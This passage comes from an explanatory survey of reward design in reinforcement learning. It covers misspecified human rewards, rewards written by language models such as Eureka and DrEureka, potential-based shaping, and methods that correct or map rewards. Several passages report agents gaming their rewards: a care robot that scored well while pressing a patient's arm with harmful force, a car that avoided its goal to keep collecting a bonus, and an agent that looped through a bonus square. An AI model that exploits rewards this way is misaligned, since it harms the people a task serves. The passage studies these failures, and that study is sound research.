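More basically, many rewards specified the wrong task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether an agent following it would eat as much as possible. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that would lead even a perfect learner to eat less than it could.

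The main cause resembles confusing reward with value. Most participants (83%) ranked the situations by how good they seemed and assigned numbers to match. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed fairly good because the agent could then eat, and one participant gave this state a reward of 0.5 per step. This worked when the food was close, but when food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward was to stay in that state and not eat. The reward found by search for Hungry-Thirsty is slightly negative in the same state, so an agent that waits by the water loses a little reward on every step. Only about 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

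The study covers one small world, and Booth and colleagues call for tests in others. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) shows how much hand-written numbers can vary in a simulated robot task. Of the 12 rewards it collected, all written by people in a short time, one gave the penalty on the robot's actions a weight of 1, compared with 7.5 in the original, heavily engineered reward.

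### Rewards written by language models

In much of the later work, language models write the rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model proposes several reward programs for a task, an agent trains on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. The programs usually contain beliefs about means. For example, if a robot has to press a button, a program may reward it for reaching toward the button and lining up with it. The method combines the two ways such knowledge enters a reward, because the model supplies the ideas and a search tests them.

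The testing matters because the first ideas are often wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of this process on the button task, in which the model wrote eight rewards and the agents trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) finds that the average candidate fails, so designers need several runs to find a good one.

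Most of *Eureka*'s experiments used one simulator and one learning algorithm. The paper argues that the method should extend easily to others because it doesn't take the algorithm as an input. But the scores that guide the search come from agents trained with that algorithm, so the winning reward can still be fitted to it. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers some evidence that this need not be a serious problem. It took intrinsic rewards that a language model had written for one algorithm and found that they also helped two others. However, the agents trained with those two algorithms also received extra inputs designed by the language model, so the benefit may not come from the rewards alone.

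Moving from a simulator to a real robot is a harder test. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors, so the search favors rewards without safety terms. They therefore asked the language model to include such terms from the start. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that a real four-legged robot moved forward at 0.0 meters per second with *Eureka*'s reward, which was tuned only in simulation. It reached 1.32 with a human-designed reward and between 1.21 and 1.83 with versions of *DrEureka*. The full *DrEureka* method also varies the simulator's physics during training, so the reward doesn't account for all of the improvement.

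The benchmark study also measured how far the best reward from each round of revision was from the one supplied with the benchmark, after discounting differences due to potential-based shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance shrank significantly over the rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and grew in 10. Distance had almost no correlation with the agents' scores. This fits the idea behind optimal rewards, that a reward can help an agent learn without resembling the objective.

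But a search is only as good as the score it uses. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but when two of the paper's authors rated videos of the agents, they judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

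## Ways to let experience correct the stored knowledge, or to renew it

An outdated reward keeps misleading an agent because experience changes the agent's value function but not its reward. Designers can store the knowledge in a form that learning overwrites, adjust the reward during the agent's life, or work out a new reward for each new task. They can also tune the reward over more varied environments, so that it contains fewer facts that may stop being true.

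### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed potential-based shaping in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra reward in addition to its ordinary one:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If γ is 1, the extra rewards cancel around any loop. For a loop through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ and back to s₀, they add up to

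$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_2)] = 0$$

If γ is below 1, the discounted sum of the extra rewards over an infinite lifetime is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

In the earlier example with two sources of food, a bonus of 0.3 kept the agent opening boxes until the chance p of food in a box fell to 0.1, although gathering was better below 0.4. Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with a potential that rises by 0.1 on each of the first three steps of the box loop and drops back to zero on the fourth. With γ = 1, the agent gains 0.1 three times and then loses 0.3. A new agent is still encouraged on its way to the box, but a complete loop adds nothing. The agent therefore compares p/4 per step from boxes with 1/10 from gathering, and switches to gathering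 when p falls below 0.4. At p = 0.15, boxes earn it 0.0375 per step, instead of 0.1125 with the bonus, so it leaves them.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that shaping the reward with a potential leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the environment's dynamics are. So if the ordinary reward is the designer's objective, an outdated potential can't make the wrong behavior optimal, even if the designer didn't foresee how the environment would change.

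It can still slow the agent down, for a reason that Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes clear. Q-learning moves each table entry in proportion to an error. With shaping, that error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The terms can be regrouped as

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\right]$$

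This error is the same as that of an agent without shaping whose table entries are all higher by Φ. So if one agent uses shaping and another instead starts with entries higher by Φ, they make identical updates when given the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, because Φ(s) raises the entries for all actions in a state equally, and the usual ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between entries.

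If an agent's starting values are too low, the time it takes to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values start high enough and actions are deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. An outdated potential could therefore leave the optimal policy unchanged but make it very slow to find.

Shaping may do even less for agents that learn by policy gradient. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

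### When the knowledge fades too soon

Experience can correct knowledge stored as starting values, but it can also erase that knowledge before it is useful. In the step condition of Boxes, the boxes stay empty for 10,000 steps. Suppose the six table entries for a half-open box start at 0.3 and all others at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try that yields no food cuts that action's entry by a tenth. After 60 visits spread evenly over the six actions, the entries fall to about 0.1, and after 270 they are below 0.003. Value spreading to nearby squares would slow this decline, but the agent has a very long time to wait. The reward found by search still gives the full bonus for opening a box when food appears.

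Singh and colleagues make the more basic objection that a guarantee about the best policy is of limited use to agents that never reach it. Agents in Boxes usually die before they finish learning, and their lifetime score depends more on how fast they learn than on the policy they would eventually learn.

In Foraging, the agent's model is wrong about where the food is, and shaping can't compensate. Shaping lowers the planned value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so their order stays the same even in a wrong model. An agent that plans fully in its model would therefore act as before and still eat about one worm in 10,000 steps. The recency reward helped because it changed which plan was best. Sorg concludes more generally that designers usually define shaping rewards without regard to the agent's properties, and that even the best shaping rewards are suboptimal for some agents and environments.

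### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

A potential over states can't reward an agent for finding something out. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the idea to potentials that depend on the agent's entire history h:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Lidayan and colleagues treat learning as a decision problem in which the state includes everything the agent has seen so far. A policy in this problem is a complete learning method, since it determines what to do after any sequence of experiences. They prove that extra rewards of this form, and only these, are guaranteed to leave the best learning method unchanged.

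One test of this used a choice between two levers that pay with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The agent has ten pulls and doesn't know which lever is which. An outer search adjusts the agent's learning method, and only that search receives the extra reward. With a potential equal to the number of times the agent pulled the lever that paid first, the search found good methods sooner and still ended with an optimal one. When the search received this count directly as a reward, it settled on a method that stuck with the lever that paid first, even when that was the worse lever.

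That theorem concerns searches over learning methods. For an ordinary agent learning one task, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result that holds if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. The extra rewards within an episode then add up to little more than the rise in the potential. Once the potential has almost stopped rising, these rewards can no longer make a clearly worse policy look like the better one.

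They demonstrated this in Mountain Car, where a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope to build speed. The car loses a point per step until it reaches the top.

- With a reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car explored farther at first but then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward.
- With the same distance as an ordinary potential, the best policy stayed the same but the car learned no faster, possibly because it lost the extra reward whenever it rolled back.
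- With a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far as the potential, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid it.

A potential with an upper limit eventually stops encouraging the agent, which makes it safe but also restricts its use. In Foraging, a potential equal to the number of different squares visited would stop encouraging exploration after nine squares, but the agent has to search again after every meal. It also would not encourage the agent to explore again if the world changed later.

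### Adjusting the reward during the agent's life

Another approach keeps the knowledge in the reward and keeps correcting it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method for agents that plan a few steps ahead with a model. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. Planning turns these weights into action probabilities, so the method can calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the agent's choice. After every step, it updates

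$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a_t)}{\mu(a_t)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\left(r_{t+1}z_{t+1} - \lambda\theta_t\right)$$

Here μ(a_t) is the probability of the action the agent took, and r is the designer's objective for that step, between 0 and 1. The vector z is a fading record of which changes in the weights would have made recent actions more likely. The term with λ pulls the weights gently toward zero, which keeps them bounded.

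For the agent with two sources of food, the method would treat the bonus for boxes as one of the weights. When the agent gathers food, r is 1 and the update mostly lowers the bonus, because a lower bonus would have made gathering more likely. When it finds food in a box, the update mostly raises the bonus. If the box is empty, r is 0, so only the pull toward zero changes the bonus. The correction therefore depends on the agent still gathering food sometimes. It will, because it chooses partly at random, but it may do so rarely if the bonus is large.

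The extra computation per step is proportional to what the agent already uses for planning. Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, where no small change improves the score. The proof assumes that the world's rules are fixed and that the step sizes α shrink toward zero. It doesn't cover an agent that has to respond to changes late in life, which needs steps that stay large enough to adjust the weights. The experiments used a constant α.

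The agents started with the designer's objective as their reward and were tested in a version of Foraging where one move in ten went the wrong way. Over 5,000 steps, adjusting the reward helped agents that planned four steps ahead or not at all, but made no difference to one that planned six. These results show that the method can add useful knowledge to a reward within a single lifetime, but not how quickly it could remove outdated knowledge, because the starting reward contained none.

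### Checking a designer's hints against the task

Gupta and colleagues start with knowledge that may already be wrong. The designer supplies one reward for the task itself and a second one with hints about how to do it. The agent learns from a mixture:

$$r_{\text{mix}} = w_0(s,a) + w_1(s)\,r_{\text{task}} + w_2(s)\,r_{\text{hint}}$$

The inner level trains a policy on this mixture, and the outer level changes w₀, w₁ and w₂ to raise the policy's score on the task reward alone. If following the hints lowers that score, the outer level can reduce their weight w₂ to zero or make it negative. The weight depends on the state, so the method can keep the hints in some states and drop them in others.

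The outer level could also do well by ignoring every hint, as long as the agent eventually learned the task. Gupta and colleagues therefore also let it choose the agent's discount factor, and they penalize high values. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to distant rewards, so it needs a mixture that gives useful feedback soon after each action.

The method was tested on Mountain Car and on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Higher scores are better.

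| How the agent uses the hints | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, bad hints | Mountain Car, good hints | Mountain Car, partly useful hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level method | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum of task reward and hints | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Attempt at potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With good hints, the two-level method does slightly worse than simple addition on CartPole, but with bad hints it keeps nearly all of its performance while simple addition fails.

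The bottom row is not a fair test of shaping. Most of these hints concerned actions, and the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell covers only potentials over states. Gupta and colleagues used the difference γr_hint(s′, a′) − r_hint(s, a), which is slightly negative when an agent follows a good hint twice in a row. This penalty helps explain why good hints gave 8.98 and bad ones 500.

In one small grid world, reaching the goal earned 100 points, and entering the center square earned 50 as a hint. An agent that adds the two rewards can earn more by entering the center repeatedly than by finishing. The two-level method learned to penalize entering the center. The hint resembles a stale bonus for a step that no longer leads anywhere, except that it was misleading from the start. To correct a hint that had once been good, the method would have to keep running after the world changed.

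Each outer step needs a policy that has largely finished learning under the current mixture. Gupta and colleagues save time by starting from the previous step's policy. They also calculate the gradient where learning has settled, instead of tracing it back through every update, so computing time and memory grow only linearly with the number of parameters.

### Learning which reward suits which task

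An agent that keeps correcting a single reward wastes what it learned in earlier tasks. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis) studies agents that face a long sequence of tasks and learn to map each task to a suitable starting reward.

Their first world added a shelter to the three-corridor maze from Foraging. The shelter breaks with probability 0.1 per step and stays broken until the agent returns to it. Each task sets a reward for eating, from 0 to 1, and a cost for every step with a broken shelter, from 0 to −1. The agent adds one term to this reward, a weight on visiting places it hasn't been to recently. A positive weight makes it explore, which suits tasks where food matters most, while a negative one keeps it near the shelter.

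The agents knew the rules of the world and the current task exactly, but they could plan only two steps ahead. Guo and colleagues compared four kinds:

- a conventional agent, which used the task's own reward;
- an agent that started each task with the task's reward and adjusted it with the method of Sorg and colleagues;
- an agent that made the same adjustments but started each task with the last task's final reward;
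- a mapping agent, which predicted a starting reward from the task's two numbers and then adjusted it.

When a task ended, the mapping agent stored the task's numbers together with the adjusted weight. For a new task, it estimated the weight from the weights it had learned for similar tasks.

Guo and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 200 tasks. The mapping agent scored highest and the conventional agent lowest, whether tasks averaged 50, 200 or 500 steps. Carrying over the reward from the previous task was better than starting afresh when tasks averaged 50 steps, but worse when they averaged 500. In a long task, the agent has time to fit its reward closely to that task, and then needs many steps to undo this if the next task requires different behavior. The mapping agent's lead over the agent that started afresh also shrank in longer tasks, since both had more time to adjust.

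The learned map was only roughly right. Guo and colleagues also found the best weight for each combination of rewards by exhaustive search. These weights were either below about −0.5 or at least 0.3, because the agent should either stay near the shelter or explore. After 50 tasks, the learned map changed gradually from −0.30 to 0.47. Near the boundary between staying and exploring, it gave weights close to zero, which the agent had to correct during the task.

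Their second test comes closer to a changing environment. Each router in a simulated computer network chose where to send its packets. Across tasks, the experimenters changed the reward, the probabilities that packets were headed for different parts of the network, or both. The map also took the numbers describing these probabilities as inputs. The mapping agents did best in all three cases, ahead of an earlier method that reused whole policies.

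Guo and colleagues explain this much as Zheng and colleagues did, by the difference between what to do and how to do it. The network test is weak evidence for this explanation because its reward had a separate weight for each pair of packet destination and action. With that many weights, a reward can represent any policy, so the map may also have stored knowledge of how to act.

The agents also had accurate descriptions of every change, which designers of a stale reward often lack. If boxes stopped holding food and the map had no input for their contents, the map would predict the same bonus as before. It could also predict poorly for a task unlike any it had stored.

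### Wider design environments

A search can keep a fragile fact out of the reward if the design environments include cases where that fact is false. The two-loop example shows how much depends on how common those cases are. Suppose boxes hold food with probability 0.9 in most environments and 0.15 in the rest, and agents live for 10,000 steps. In the first kind, let a bonus of 0.3 save each new agent 50 items of food by helping it discover boxes sooner. In the second kind, the bonus keeps a trained agent at the boxes, which costs it 0.0625 items per step, or about 625 over its life. Compared with no bonus, the bonus raises the average as long as

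$$50\,(1-q) > 625\,q$$

where q is the share of environments of the second kind. The search would therefore keep the bonus if q were below about 7%. A few unusual environments would not remove the fragile fact, even though it does great damage there.

If q were 20%, the search would reject the bonus of 0.3, but agents in the other 80% of environments would lose their head start. A smaller bonus might be a compromise, since with any bonus below 0.25 a trained agent chooses gathering when p is 0.15 and boxes when p is 0.9. But if the environments also included boxes with p just below 0.4, where gathering is only slightly better, almost any bonus would lead to the wrong choice in some of them. A single number can therefore record less about any one environment when the environments are more varied.

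A reward with more inputs can avoid some of this loss. If it could depend on whether recent boxes had held food, the search could find a reward that gives the bonus while boxes are full and withdraws it after several empty ones. A network that takes the agent's history as input could learn such a rule, but only if some training lives included boxes that stopped holding food. More inputs and more environments also make the search require more computation, because there are more rewards to consider and each must be tested over more lives to get a reliable average.

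Designers can also choose inputs that keep their meaning from one environment to the next. Singh and colleagues cite Konidaris and Barto, who separate features tied to the agent from features tied to a particular problem. The recency feature in Foraging is tied to the agent, because "how long since I last did this here" means the same in any world, whereas the usefulness of a reward for standing in the north-east corner depends on what is there.

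However, an input can stop being useful even if its meaning stays the same. If worms in Foraging always reappeared where the agent had just eaten, the recency feature would have the same meaning, but rewarding it would be harmful.

### What the designer must still be able to measure

Designing the reward for a wider range of environments requires no information once the agent is in use, but the other remedies do. An agent with potential-based shaping has to receive the designer's objective as its ordinary reward, and the online and two-level methods adjust their rewards to raise a score on that objective. The mapping agent needs a description of the new task as well as the objective. If the designer could count food in a simulator but can't count it where the agent now works, these methods have no measure of the objective to correct the reward against.

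Even when the objective is available, noise limits how quickly it can reveal a problem, and a small error can lead to a larger total loss than a large one before there is good evidence of it. In the two-loop example, if p has fallen to 0.15, the agent needs to open about eight boxes before the true value is two standard errors below 0.4, the value below which gathering is better. This takes roughly 33 steps, during which the agent loses about two items of food. If p has fallen only to 0.35, the same test takes about 360 boxes, or more than 1,400 steps. The agent loses much less food per step in that case, but over so many more steps that the total loss is about 18 items.

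These figures assume that the designer sees the result of every box. If the objective can be measured only as a total at the end of a life, such as the number of surviving offspring, the agent can't use it to correct its reward in time. Only the next generation can benefit, and by then the world may have changed again.
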